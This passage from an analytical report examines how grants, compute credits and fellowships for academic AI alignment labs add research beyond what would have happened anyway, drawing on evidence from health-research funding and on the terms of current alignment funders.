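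Displacement is therefore probably most likely in the richest departments, where a professor may have several other grants and colleagues who can help with costs. But even a rich department can have a new professor with no grants. Poorer departments have lost some support, because an NSF programme that gave first grants to computing professors at less research-intensive universities is currently inactive.

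A poorer department isn't necessarily the best place for the next grant. Its professors may teach more, and it may have few PhD students or nobody to help run large experiments. The Swedish colleges' results are encouraging, but their new funding was long-term and also increased their research workforce. A one-year grant to a single professor might achieve much less.

### From health research to machine learning

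The logic of displacement should apply to machine learning. The advantage of fellowships over research grants may carry over too, since a new PhD graduate has fewer options within academia than an established professor. But the NIH data are from 1980 to 2000, and nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for machine learning or alignment.

The size of the effect could be very different for a machine learning lab. A typical machine learning paper costs roughly $40,000, by the earlier estimate that left out tuition and the professor's time, so $1.7 million would cover more than 40 papers. If a grant let a lab run projects that nobody else would fund, it could add many more papers than an NIH grant did. But cheap research is also easier to continue without a grant, by using the university's GPUs and students who are paid to teach. A lab whose professor has no more time for supervision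 might add almost nothing.

A machine learning postdoc who fails to get a fellowship may leave for a well-paid company job, an option fewer biologists have, instead of finding another academic funder. A fellowship might therefore keep more people in universities than fellowships did in health research. However, companies also give universities money and computing time, which makes it easier to replace a lost grant. We don't know which effect is larger.

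Results should at least appear sooner in machine learning, where projects often take months. Ghirelli and colleagues found that the benefits of ERC grants, where there were any, tended to show up after seven or more years. After two or three years, a funder could compare applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed out, provided that it had kept its review scores and followed the people it rejected.

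## What do alignment funders offer academic labs, and what would recipients have done without it?

Alignment funders offer academic labs cash, computing time and fellowships, mostly for one to three years at a time. Some grantmakers and recipients have said that the work wouldn't have happened otherwise. They may be right, but they have an interest in saying so, and counting grants or papers doesn't show what the recipients would have done without the support.

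### What is on offer

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the Alignment Project with a coalition of other governments, charities and companies. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The awards total over £27 million, or about £450,000 each on average, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Winners can also get cloud computing and advice from the institute's researchers.

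Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of AI safety work. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it planned to spend roughly $40 million on technical research. Labs could request funding for salaries, computing, fees for using companies' models, or the cost of starting a new professor's lab.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mainly supports academic research. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* lists two tiers of grants for 2026 and their sizes. Applicants could request computing and data storage as well as money, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences- Science of Trustworthy AI*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes a joint call that Schmidt Sciences also manages, on the safety of systems with many AI agents.

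The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, gives computing time instead of money. In *Compute Cluster*, it describes a shared machine with 256 A100 GPUs, free to approved safety projects, and a team that helps people use it.

| Programme | Size of award | Usual length | Overhead allowed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million, plus compute | 6 to 24 months | 20% of labour costs, or a calculated amount | Closed, with a similar round unlikely in 2026 |
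| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | $50,000 to $5 million | 6 to 24 months for a single project | 10% of direct costs | Closed |
| Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million | 1 to 3 years | 10% | Closed in May 2026 |
| Joint call on multi-agent safety | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million | 1 to 2 years | 10% on projects that Schmidt funds | Closed in August 2026 |
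| Center for AI Safety cluster | Time on 256 A100s | Approved project by project | Not applicable | Not accepting applications |

All five appear to be closed, so a professor with a new idea in December 2026 would have to wait or try elsewhere. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists some smaller options. Manifund, an online platform, can make a grant within days, and the Long-Term Future Fund gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects.

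Fellowships fund a person rather than a project. OpenAI's Superalignment programme, announced in December 2023, offered graduate students $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has offered fellowships to PhD students and postdocs.

### What the overhead rules change

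Most of these funders pay much less overhead than the US government does. With a 10% cap instead of a 50% rate, the Vermont student costs $44,748 a year instead of $61,020, and a cloud GPU-hour costs $2.20 instead of $3.

The university's costs don't fall when a funder pays less of them. Stanford charges extra tuition on low-overhead grants, which would cancel most of the $16,272 saved on a student like Vermont's. Open Philanthropy also said it could try to give the money as a gift if a university waived overhead on donations.

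*The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, offers universities a simple option of claiming overhead at 20% of labour costs and none on other spending. This makes renting GPUs cheaper than on a typical federal grant. Buying them is harder, because the institute pays for minor equipment but not for capital spending for long-term use, such as building a cluster.

### Who can a short grant pay?

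The AI Security Institute wanted Alignment Project grants to begin about two weeks after the university signed the agreement. At a webinar, applicants asked how they could hire anyone in that time. The institute replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that they could build recruitment into their timetable. The money could pay PhD students and postdocs, but wasn't meant to cover a whole four-year PhD.

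A professor who won a grant in November would therefore find it much easier to hire a postdoc or move a current student onto the project than to take on a new PhD student, who would also need other funding for the later years. For a current student, the grant would mostly redirect existing research or replace money that already supported it. It would add more research if the student had been teaching to earn a stipend or was about to leave.

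The institute pays monthly in arrears, so the university has to pay the salaries first. It also ends the agreement if the lead researcher moves to another university. These terms probably matter little to a rich department, but a small college may find it harder to advance the money, and a young professor who is about to move may not want the grant.

The rules also make some newcomers harder to fund. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the AI Security Institute welcomes researchers who have never considered alignment before but won't pay for training, because it expects teams to have the skills they need. This could stop a biologist who needs six months to learn how to run experiments on language models, though it may not affect an economist who plans to apply economics to AI.

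Grants also don't always free up the professor's time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* covers research staff and compute but excludes personnel costs for teaching, which seems to rule out paying a replacement teacher. The 3.5-project lab described earlier needed another student less than it needed fifty hours of the professor's time. Alignment Project grants can cover part of an investigator's salary, but this gives the lab more supervision only if the university reduces the professor's other duties.

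Start-up money could persuade a new PhD to open an alignment lab rather than join a company, and Open Philanthropy told people they could apply even if they might choose industry. But universities normally give new professors start-up money themselves. If a university reduces its offer because a foundation is paying, some of the grant saves the university money instead of adding to alignment research.

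### Three grants and their likely alternatives

The AI Security Institute highlighted three of its 60 grants to show the range of the programme. Without the funding, the three recipients would probably have done quite different things.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives affect behaviour, to the control of AI systems. Without the grant, they would almost certainly have kept doing research, but probably more of it on other parts of economics. The grant seems to have redirected their work, although they may already have been interested in AI, in which case it changed less.

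LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe by design. LawZero exists to do this work, so it would probably have continued anyway. The grant may have sped up or expanded the project, or freed LawZero's other money for something else.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed before the grant. The method is supposed to make the outcome of training more predictable. The grant may well be paying for tests at a scale the researchers couldn't otherwise have afforded, and for work on whether predictable training helps with alignment.

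These are guesses based on short descriptions. The AI Security Institute's announcement doesn't give the winners' previous research subjects or their other grants. The institute should have some of this information, because applicants had to declare any other funding for the project and list up to five relevant pieces of earlier work. Publishing even a summary would show how many winners were new to alignment.

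### Asking people what they would have done

The AI Security Institute's separate Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000, but only for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (*Grants*).

Funders are right to ask whether a project depends on their grant, but almost every applicant has a reason to say yes. Many honest applicants would still be wrong, because they can't know whether another funder will later accept the same idea. Many unsuccessful NIH applicants probably found another funder for theirs. Funders also can't tell from a lab's current grants what it will win next year.

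A funder that supported only projects that would not happen without its grant would also have to turn down some of the best proposals, because other funders want them too. It could instead accept that some excellent projects would have happened anyway, and reduce the value it assigns to each project by the chance of other funding. A project with a 40% chance of other funding would then be worth 60% of its full value, before considering what the other funder would do with the money it didn't spend.

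Grantmakers at Coefficient Giving believe their grants often change what researchers do. Jake Mendel, of its technical safety team, described one case in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025). Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of compute for an experiment. Mendel encouraged Gross to think bigger, and after several conversations Gross and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million to start something much more ambitious. They later founded Theorem, a company that works on using mathematics to check whether software does what it should.

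Mendel reports that Gross and Agrawal say they would have been very unlikely to set such large goals without the grant. This is plausible, but it concerns only the size of their goals, and they might have found $10,000 for the original experiment elsewhere. The example also doesn't involve a university lab, and Mendel chose it to persuade people to become grantmakers.

A colleague commented on the post that Mendel had funded dozens of projects, and that many of the researchers wouldn't otherwise have worked on AI safety. The colleague didn't say how many researchers this applied to or what the claim was based on. Open Philanthropy had similarly reported seeing many researchers switch into safety.

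As with the Swedish foundation's targeted calls, researchers who move into alignment after getting a grant may not have moved because of it. News about AI gives them many other reasons to do so. If talking to someone like Mendel is what changes researchers' minds, the grantmaker deserves some credit even for those who didn't get a grant, but the money itself did less than it seems.

### Papers that thank a cluster

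The Center for AI Safety asks users of its cluster to include a sentence from its *New Project Approval Form* in their acknowledgements. This makes it easy to count the papers that used the cluster, but it doesn't show how many of them would not have been written without it.

Suppose ten papers acknowledge the cluster, but the experiments for six of them could have run on the university's own GPUs a few weeks later. The cluster made only four of the papers possible and sped up the other six. But moving those six projects to the cluster also freed university GPU time for other students, whose papers won't mention the cluster. The number of papers that acknowledge the cluster can therefore overstate or understate its effect.

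The cluster is large enough for the difference to matter. Its 256 GPUs, running constantly, provide about 2.2 million GPU-hours a year, worth about $4.5 million at $2 an hour. That would be enough for around 760 papers using the typical amount of compute estimated earlier, although safety projects that apply for a cluster probably need more.

The Center for AI Safety says in *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* that it hopes to support research that would otherwise be infeasible, and that it is mainly looking for applications from professors because capacity is limited. Its records of past jobs could help test whether it has supported such research. A job that used four GPUs for a week could probably have run elsewhere, but one that used 64 at once is more likely to have depended on the cluster's fast connections between machines, since many academics don't have access to anything similar.

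The centre also has to approve each new project and excludes research that mainly makes AI more capable. A professor who is short of GPUs therefore has a reason to choose a safety project, which could bring some labs into the field. They also have a reason to describe a project they were already planning as safety research. Comparing the approved projects with the lab's earlier papers would help show which of these happened.

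### Is money what alignment research lacks?

Some funders say they are short of grantmakers rather than money. In May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an appeal for job applicants by Coefficient Giving, argued that donors wanted to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years but had too few people to find and check projects. Coefficient Giving itself expected to give about $1 billion to AI work in 2026. Hiring one fewer grantmaker would usually leave millions of dollars unspent for another year.

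Mendel made a similar argument in 2025. The technical safety team had tripled its staff, and its grants would grow from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Mendel thought the quality of the grants had stayed about the same. This fits a shortage of grantmakers but doesn't prove it, because an organisation that plans to spend more will also hire more people.

One sceptical reader of the 2026 post, who had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for another fund, named five organisations that they said could each use another $10 million well, and asked why Coefficient Giving didn't fund them. A grantmaker there replied that some groups wanted to depend less on one funder, some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and others were waiting for a review.

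Only the waiting groups are clear evidence that staff are the limit. If a group is useful but falls below the standard, money is still scarce in the sense that the funder has better uses for it. None of the five is a university lab, so the exchange is weak evidence of how many good academic projects go unfunded.

If a funder has no time to read a lab's proposal, the effect on the lab is much the same as if the funder had no money. Coefficient Giving expected a new grantmaker to direct at least $30 million in grants in the first year. Over 1,800 working hours, that is about $17,000 an hour, so a day spent on a $50,000 grant to a lab displaces more than $130,000 in other grants. This gives a funder in that position good reason to prefer large organisations. Coefficient Giving has closed an open call so that its staff could spend more time designing new projects and finding people to lead them.

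The *AI safety funder bulletin* also suggests that academic grants are a small part of the total. It estimates that Coefficient Giving made $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025, usually after its own research rather than in response to applications. Schmidt Sciences, which focuses on academics, gave $10 million in 27 grants. We can't calculate the academic share from the bulletin's figures because many are best guesses and Coefficient Giving funds some academics too.

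A new funder could therefore add a lot by reviewing proposals that the largest funder doesn't have time for, and less by paying for projects that funder already likes. Grantmakers' knowledge of the subject also matters. Mendel's colleague thought that, without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in theory and in interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Another commenter, who had three calls with Coefficient Giving, thought that most of its grantmakers still lacked a good technical understanding of the hardest parts of alignment. That is one critic's opinion, but a professor whose subject no grantmaker understands may well have fewer funders to approach.

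More money for other organisations can also make it harder for academic labs to hire. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to consider larger compute budgets and higher salaries to compete for talent. A university lab trying to hire the same postdoc would then have to compete with well-funded nonprofits as well as companies.

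Older discussions put more weight on interest and expertise. The person who started the forum thread *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety* thought the difficulty was getting academics genuinely interested. Another commenter disagreed, saying that academics choose work that is doable, important, interesting, publishable and fundable, and that importance and interest were the smallest obstacles. The 800 applications to the Alignment Project suggest that many researchers are now at least willing to propose alignment work when there is money for it, though some may have adapted existing projects.

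Supervision may be a more lasting problem. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argued that universities have many senior researchers who can train younger ones. A commenter on the post replied that most people doing safety research in academia seemed to have advisers without much insight into long-term alignment. If that is still true, a professor with plenty of time to supervise may still be little help in choosing the right question. A grant that pays only for the student wouldn't solve this, but regular advice from researchers like those at the AI Security Institute might. Some labs also lack access to companies' unreleased models, and money alone can't buy that access.

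*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* argues that research needs money for staff, computing and offices, and that a lack of funding can force people who already work on safety to stop. This is clearly true of a postdoc whose contract is about to end. But a lab that needs money to exist may still be unable to use another $200,000 well.

The Alignment Project's results don't settle the question either. The institute may have turned down the other 41 shortlisted proposals because it had run out of money or because it didn't think they were good enough. Funding them all at the average amount would have cost about £18 million. If the institute published how many it would have funded with a larger budget, other funders would have a much better idea of how many good projects remain unfunded.

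### Following the 41 who missed out

Those 41 applicants could provide much better evidence about what the grants achieved. Their ideas were good enough to reach the shortlist, and they wrote full proposals for the same programme at the same time as the winners. The institute, or an outside researcher with its permission, could follow both groups for several years.

The easiest thing to find out would be whether the rejected projects went ahead anyway, and who paid for them. If all 41 people replied and half the projects had gone ahead, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. That would be precise enough to distinguish a programme in which 20% of the projects would have happened anyway from one in which 80% would have.

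Effects on the number of papers would be harder to detect. Suppose the number of papers each applicant published over the period had a standard deviation of six (an invented figure). With 60 winners and 41 others, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 2.4 papers, so a real gain of one paper, like the one found in US health research, could easily go unnoticed. Funders could get a clearer answer by combining their records.

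The study would need to identify everyone's alignment papers by their content, not by whether the acknowledgments mention the Alignment Project. It should also record what happened to the students and postdocs named in the proposals. A grant that kept someone in research might matter more than an extra paper, and the paper count wouldn't show it.

Winners probably had better proposals on average. If better proposals are also more likely to find money elsewhere, using rejected applicants to estimate what winners would have done without the grants will overstate the grants' effect. Comparing only proposals with similar scores would reduce this problem, but AI Security Institute guidance allowed each funder in the coalition to score applications by its own criteria, so there may be no single cutoff score. One solution would be to take proposals that funders disagreed about and compare those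 that got money with those that narrowly missed it.

All the shortlisted applicants, including those later rejected, also spent several weeks improving their proposals with one of the institute's researchers. If that help drew rejected applicants into alignment, comparing them with winners would measure the effect of the money but not of the advice. To measure both, the institute would need to follow some of the roughly 700 people who weren't shortlisted, starting with those who came closest.

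## Which form of alignment grant adds most, and for which lab?

Cash is usually the safest form of grant, because a lab can spend it on whatever it lacks. Compute credits can do more when a lab has experiments ready but no way to rent GPUs, or when the funder can get computing cheaply. The best choice of lab depends heavily on what each lab would have done without the grant, and nobody knows that well enough to rank them firmly.

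### A fifth of the budget

Suppose a lab has $200,000 a year to spend as it likes and always spends a fifth of its budget on compute. That share is an assumption, though it is close to the 22% estimated earlier for a typical paper.

| Grant | Spent on compute | Spent on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| $100,000 in cash | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| $100,000 in credits | $100,000 | $200,000 |
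| $30,000 in cash | $46,000 | $184,000 |
| $30,000 in credits | $46,000 | $184,000 |

With $100,000 in credits, the lab gets $40,000 more compute than it would have bought with the same amount in cash. It must value the extra compute at less than $40,000, or it would have spent the cash on it.

The $30,000 in credits works exactly like cash. The lab wants $46,000 of compute, so it uses the credits, buys another $16,000 and spends the money it has saved on other things. Credits act like cash up to this amount:

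$$C^{*} = \frac{s}{1-s}\,B$$

*B* is the lab's flexible budget and *s* is the share it would spend on compute. Here the limit is $50,000.

Above the limit, the loss depends on how easily compute can replace other inputs. If a lab must use them in fixed proportions, and its $200,000 of other spending supports only $50,000 of compute, half of the $100,000 in credits goes unused and the grant is worth $50,000 in cash. Under the more flexible Cobb–Douglas function, the extra GPUs still help a little, and the credits are worth about $87,000.

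Economists have tested the same theory on food stamps. Hoynes and Schanzenbach (2009), in *Consumption Responses to In-Kind Transfers*, studied the program's gradual introduction across US counties between 1961 and 1975. A dollar of food stamps changed households' food spending by about as much as a dollar of income did. As the theory predicts, the increase was larger for households likely to receive more in stamps than they would have chosen to spend on food.

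Hastings and Shapiro (2018), in *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent*, used detailed shopping records and reached a different conclusion. Each extra dollar of food benefits raised food spending by 50 to 60 cents, much more than a dollar of cash did, even for households that already spent more than their benefits on food. Hastings and Shapiro explain this by mental accounting, in which people treat money differently depending on its label. A professor might likewise treat credits as money for experiments and use more compute than they would have bought with a $30,000 grant, but a study of families' grocery spending is weak evidence about labs.

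### When credits can beat cash

The example assumes the lab can move money freely. If a federal grant sets aside $40,000 for compute and $160,000 for students, $30,000 in credits won't pay for more student time unless the agency lets the lab change its budget.

It also assumes that the lab can buy compute. Most academics in the 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues had no cloud budget. Some of them may find a free university cluster sufficient, so credits would add little. Others may want cloud time but have no practical way to buy it, and for them credits could be worth more than their price. Neither group would have any cloud spending on record, so a funder has to ask each lab whether it wants cloud time.

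Overhead can also make credits the better grant. If the university adds 50%, a $100,000 cash grant leaves about $67,000 to spend. Credits that bypass the university's accounts may avoid this charge. They would then be better than cash for the flexible lab, which gets $87,000 of value from them, but not for the lab with a fixed recipe, which gets only $50,000. With the 10% overhead that many alignment funders allow, cash leaves about $91,000 and is better for both labs.

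A bulk discount could matter even more. If a funder can buy computing at half price, the $100,000 in credits costs it $50,000, and the credits are worth at least that much to each lab.

Credits for a large cluster may also help a lab more than cash if it needs many well-connected GPUs at once. But the lab needs someone who knows how to use the cluster, and it gains nothing from credits that expire while it is looking for an engineer.

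### What each form is for

For each form of grant, the table lists the shortage it relieves, the money or effort it is most likely to replace, and a sign that it suits a lab. Much of the table is inference from the evidence in earlier sections.

| Form | Shortage it relieves | What it is most likely to replace | Sign that it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student salary | Paid PhD places | A teaching post or the professor's other grants | The professor has time and a good applicant, but no money |
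| Postdoc salary | Researchers who need little supervision | Another grant for the same person | A named postdoc's contract is about to end |
| Engineer salary | Skill in running large jobs | Help from university staff | GPUs or credits sit unused |
| Top-up for a professor | A supervisor who would otherwise leave | A raise from the university | A firm outside offer, and nobody to take over the students |
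| Teaching relief | Supervision time | Relief the university would have given anyway | Drafts wait weeks for comments, and the department agrees to reduce teaching |
| Compute credits | GPUs | Time on the university's cluster | Tested code and a list of experiments to run |
| Portable fellowship | Paid places in whichever lab the student picks | An assistantship or the adviser's grant | Good supervisors lack money for students |

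### Salaries matter most in a lab with one grant

Delayed health research grants provide good evidence about where salary money makes a difference. Tham, Staudt and colleagues used US tax records to follow people in labs whose main NIH grant came up for renewal (*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, 2024). All the renewals eventually succeeded, but over 20% arrived more than 30 days late.

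In labs with only one such grant, a delay made PhD students and postdocs 6.1 percentage points more likely to have no job in the US, an increase of about 60%. Tham and colleagues estimate that 70% of these people had left the country, and nearly all of them published less. Professors' employment didn't change. In labs with several of these grants, the delay had no effect on employment.

Delays of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. One professor told Tham and colleagues that a technician had started another job by the time the money came. Emergency salary money therefore has to arrive within weeks, preferably before the old grant ends. An alignment lab with a single grant is probably at least as vulnerable to losing staff, since a company may be ready to hire its postdocs.

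It is harder to say which kind of researcher to pay for. *Bringing the lab back in* (2015), a study of MIT biology labs from 1966 to 2000, found that postdocs accounted for most of the publications, but that graduate students and technicians were as important as postdocs for breakthroughs. These findings are correlations, and they may not apply to machine learning labs today.

Now that AI agents can do much of the programming, a grant to pay an engineer who mostly writes code for small experiments is probably worth less than before. A grant may still be worthwhile if the engineer can keep a large training run going, perhaps for several labs at once. According to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, most of the technical AI safety organisations interviewed expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes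 over more of the day-to-day work.

### Keeping a professor or freeing one

Top-ups are an expensive way to retain professors because most would have stayed anyway. A top-up makes more sense for a professor with a firm offer from elsewhere, especially if several alignment students would lose their only suitable supervisor. Even then, a funder should first ask whether the university will match the offer.

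Teaching relief is meant to give professors more time for research, which money usually can't buy. Nur-tegin, Venugopalan and Young (2020), in *Teaching Load and Other Determinants of Research Output Among University Faculty*, found that professors who taught more did less research, and that the quality of their research suffered more than the quantity. But universities may assign more teaching to professors who do less research, which could explain part of the relationship.

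De Philippis (2021) studied a natural experiment that gave professors stronger incentives to do research. The professors moved effort from teaching to research, so the two seem to compete for the same hours. But the study was about incentives rather than course loads, and a professor who taught one fewer course might spend the time writing grant proposals.

A funder could also pay for a part-time administrator, which may not require the department's permission. The administrator could take over paperwork, as AI agents might, and so free time for supervision.

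### Fellowships that move with the student

A portable fellowship lets a student choose a lab that has time for them but no money. This should help match students with supervisors, although students may instead choose a famous professor who is already too busy.

Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021), in *Training across the academy*, compared people who won the NSF's graduate fellowship between 1995 and 2005 with similar people who received only an honourable mention. Winning raised the chance of finishing a PhD by 2.5 percentage points and of taking a first job in academic research by 4.3 points, but had no significant effect on getting a tenure-track job. Winners also published more, though the gain was smaller for the top performers. They were more likely to write papers with their adviser, so having their own funding evidently didn't isolate them from the lab.

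A gain of 2.5 percentage points means one more completed PhD for every 40 fellowships. The NSF now budgets $159,000 for each fellowship, so an extra PhD would cost about $6.4 million if completion were the only benefit. The effect is small because most people with an honourable mention did a PhD anyway, usually paid for by a research or teaching assistantship. When a student wins a fellowship, the university can give the assistantship they would have held to someone else. The value of a fellowship to an alignment funder therefore depends largely on whether that other student also works on alignment.

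Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023) found in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* that an NIH fellowship raised a postdoc's chance of winning a later NIH research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points. Rejected applicants had other options, such as a job on their mentor's grant.

Heggeness and colleagues also argue that researchers shouldn't estimate the effect of these fellowships by comparing applicants on either side of a funding line. After reviewers score the applications, NIH staff weigh them against their institute's priorities, so applications with better scores aren't always funded first. This makes Jacob and Lefgren's estimate that the same fellowship increased publications by 20% less certain, although their analysis did allow for some awards made out of score order.

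### If the fellow joins a company

Suppose a fellowship pays for three years of a PhD, and the student then joins an AI company's safety team. The university research still counts toward the fellowship's value, but it is unclear how much of the later work does.

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, by a researcher about to join a company's safety team, lists advantages of working there, including access to unreleased models, far more compute, and the ability to influence the company's systems without first persuading outsiders to read a paper. *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that some safety jobs are very hard to fill, so losing a good candidate for one of them would matter.

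However, the first of these posts notes that many more people want to join safety teams than the companies can hire, so the next candidate may be almost as good. Researchers there also have less freedom to choose their questions, and publishing can be difficult. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* is more pessimistic, arguing that one more researcher is unlikely to make a company much safer and may have to keep any important discovery within the company.

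A funder can roughly combine these arguments by multiplying the value of the company work by the share that a replacement wouldn't have done. Suppose a year on the safety team is worth 1.5 years in an academic lab because of better access. If the next candidate would have achieved 80% as much, each year counts as 0.3 of an academic year. If the job was hard to fill and the next candidate would have achieved only 30% as much, each year counts as 1.05. The year counts for nothing if the student would have joined the same team without the fellowship. A funder who wants independent research, or more people to train students, would use a value well below 1.5.

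Some former fellows join AI companies but don't work on safety. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* examined 647 current participants and alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships. It estimated that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety and 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Clay made both estimates quickly and included only people who had listed the fellowship on LinkedIn. *MATS alumni impact analysis*, about one of the nine programmes, mentions two people working on pre-training at Anthropic, one of whom combined it with alignment. These programmes are much shorter than a PhD fellowship and attract people who already care about safety, so an academic fellowship might lose more people to other work.

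### Three labs and $100,000

The additional alignment work from a grant can be estimated with one formula:

$$A = \frac{n \times u \times (1-f)}{C}$$

- *n* is the number of projects the grant pays for that the lab can actually complete.
- *u* is the value of each project for alignment, where 1 is a typical project by an experienced alignment lab.
- *f* is the share of the work that would have happened anyway.
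- *C* is the cost to the funder, in units of $100,000.

Every number in the following example is an assumption.

The first lab is rich, already works on alignment and wants another postdoc. A $100,000 grant pays for 2.5 projects at about $40,000 each. The lab has several other grants, so 70% of the work would have happened anyway.

The second lab is short of compute. It has paid students, tested code and five alignment experiments waiting, each needing $20,000 in credits. The students have time for only three. Each project is worth 0.8, because the lab can test only fairly small models. A free computing programme would have made 30% of the work possible.

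The third is a strong machine learning lab that is new to alignment. It completes only two projects because its researchers spend the first months learning the subject. Each project is worth 0.7 because newcomers may choose less useful questions. The lab would have done 20% of the work without the grant.

| Lab | Grant | *n* | *u* | *f* | Additional work per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich alignment lab | Postdoc salary | 2.5 | 1 | 70% | 0.75 |
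| Compute-poor lab | Credits | 3 | 0.8 | 30% | 1.68 |
| Lab new to alignment | Salary and some compute | 2 | 0.7 | 20% | 1.12 |

The compute-poor lab comes first and the rich lab last. But this order comes almost entirely from the guesses about *f*. If *f* is the same for all three labs, the rich lab narrowly comes first:

| Share that would have happened anyway | Rich alignment lab | Compute-poor lab | Lab new to alignment |
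|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.50 | 2.40 | 1.40 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

The original ranking can change if we vary *f*, the share of a lab's work that would have happened anyway, for one lab at a time. The rich lab overtakes the new lab if the rich lab's *f* is below 55%, and overtakes the compute-poor lab if it is below 33%. The compute-poor lab falls to second place if its *f* is above 53%, and to last if it is above 69%. The new lab falls to last if its *f* is above 46%.

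Any of these values is possible. Many unsuccessful NIH applicants seem to have found other money, which suggests a high *f* for established labs. Rejected applicants to the Swedish foundation's targeted calls changed subject about as much as the winners did, so *f* could also be high for a lab new to alignment.

The formula also counts money that the grant frees as worth nothing. The rich lab's other grants would no longer pay for the 70% of the work that was going to happen anyway. If the lab spent 60% of the freed money on equally good alignment projects, its total would rise from 0.75 to 1.80, enough to put it first. The new lab would probably spend freed money on its old subject. A funder considering a rich lab should therefore ask what its other grants would pay for next.

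The size of the grant matters as well. The compute-poor lab can run only three of its experiments, which together cost $60,000, so the last $40,000 in credits adds nothing. A $60,000 grant would produce the same work, at a rate of 2.8 per $100,000.

Cash would be better still if the lab could rent GPUs. With 10% overhead, the three experiments would cost $66,000, leaving $34,000 for student time or other needs. Credits are better for this lab only if it can't easily buy compute or the funder gets a good discount.

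The lab new to alignment may most need time to learn. Myers wrote in 2019 that they knew of no grant meant just to let scientists change their lab's focus, since funders nearly always expect new research. A funder could pay for a postdoc from an experienced alignment lab to join the new one for a year. This would probably raise *u*, and possibly *n*, but the experienced lab would lose a postdoc for that year.

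### The case for bundles

When one input can't easily replace another, adding both can increase output by more than the sum of the gains from adding each alone. In the 3.5-project lab described earlier, a fifth student alone adds nothing and another 150 hours of supervision alone adds half a project, but the two together add 1.5 projects.

The 12-week MATS programme gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 compute budget, housing, meals, a mentor and a research manager (*Apply to MATS Summer 2026*). At $2 per GPU-hour, the compute budget would cover the GPU time for about two typical papers. Bundling this support makes sense for newcomers who might otherwise lack the GPUs to test a good idea, or someone to tell them that their experiment is flawed.

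An established lab already has some of what a bundle provides. If it has plenty of GPUs, the bundle's compute will probably replace compute it already uses or sit idle, as in the example with $100,000 in credits. A funder can reduce this waste by letting labs exchange unused compute for salary funding.

### Letting the lab choose

Professors' needs vary a great deal. Bertolotti and colleagues estimated how much each researcher's output depended on funding and on research time. For about a fifth of the sample, the weight on funding was above 0.6 or below 0.2. In their model, if research time stayed the same, 10% more funding would raise output by about 6% at a weight of 0.6 and 2% at a weight of 0.2. The weights varied widely even within narrow fields, so a funder can't tell what a lab needs from its field alone.

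This is a good reason to let applicants choose the form of their grant. However, professors may choose what makes their own life easier or helps their non-alignment projects. They will also tend to prefer cash to credits of the same value, because cash can buy compute and other things, so you can learn little from their choice about whether they are short of GPUs.

A funder with a discount on computing could learn more about a lab by letting it choose between $100,000 in cash and $150,000 in credits. Ignoring overhead, the credits would be worth about $111,000 in cash to the lab with the Cobb–Douglas function, so it would take them. They would still be worth only $50,000 to the lab with the fixed recipe, so it would take the cash. The offer would cost the funder no more than giving every lab cash if the discount was at least a third.

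Applicants could also choose between a larger grant and a longer one. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked US professors how hypothetical grants would affect their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not those without tenure. Both longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed. A tenured professor with an uncertain alignment idea might therefore make good use of five years of modest funding. A postdoc whose contract is about to end has a more immediate need for a salary.
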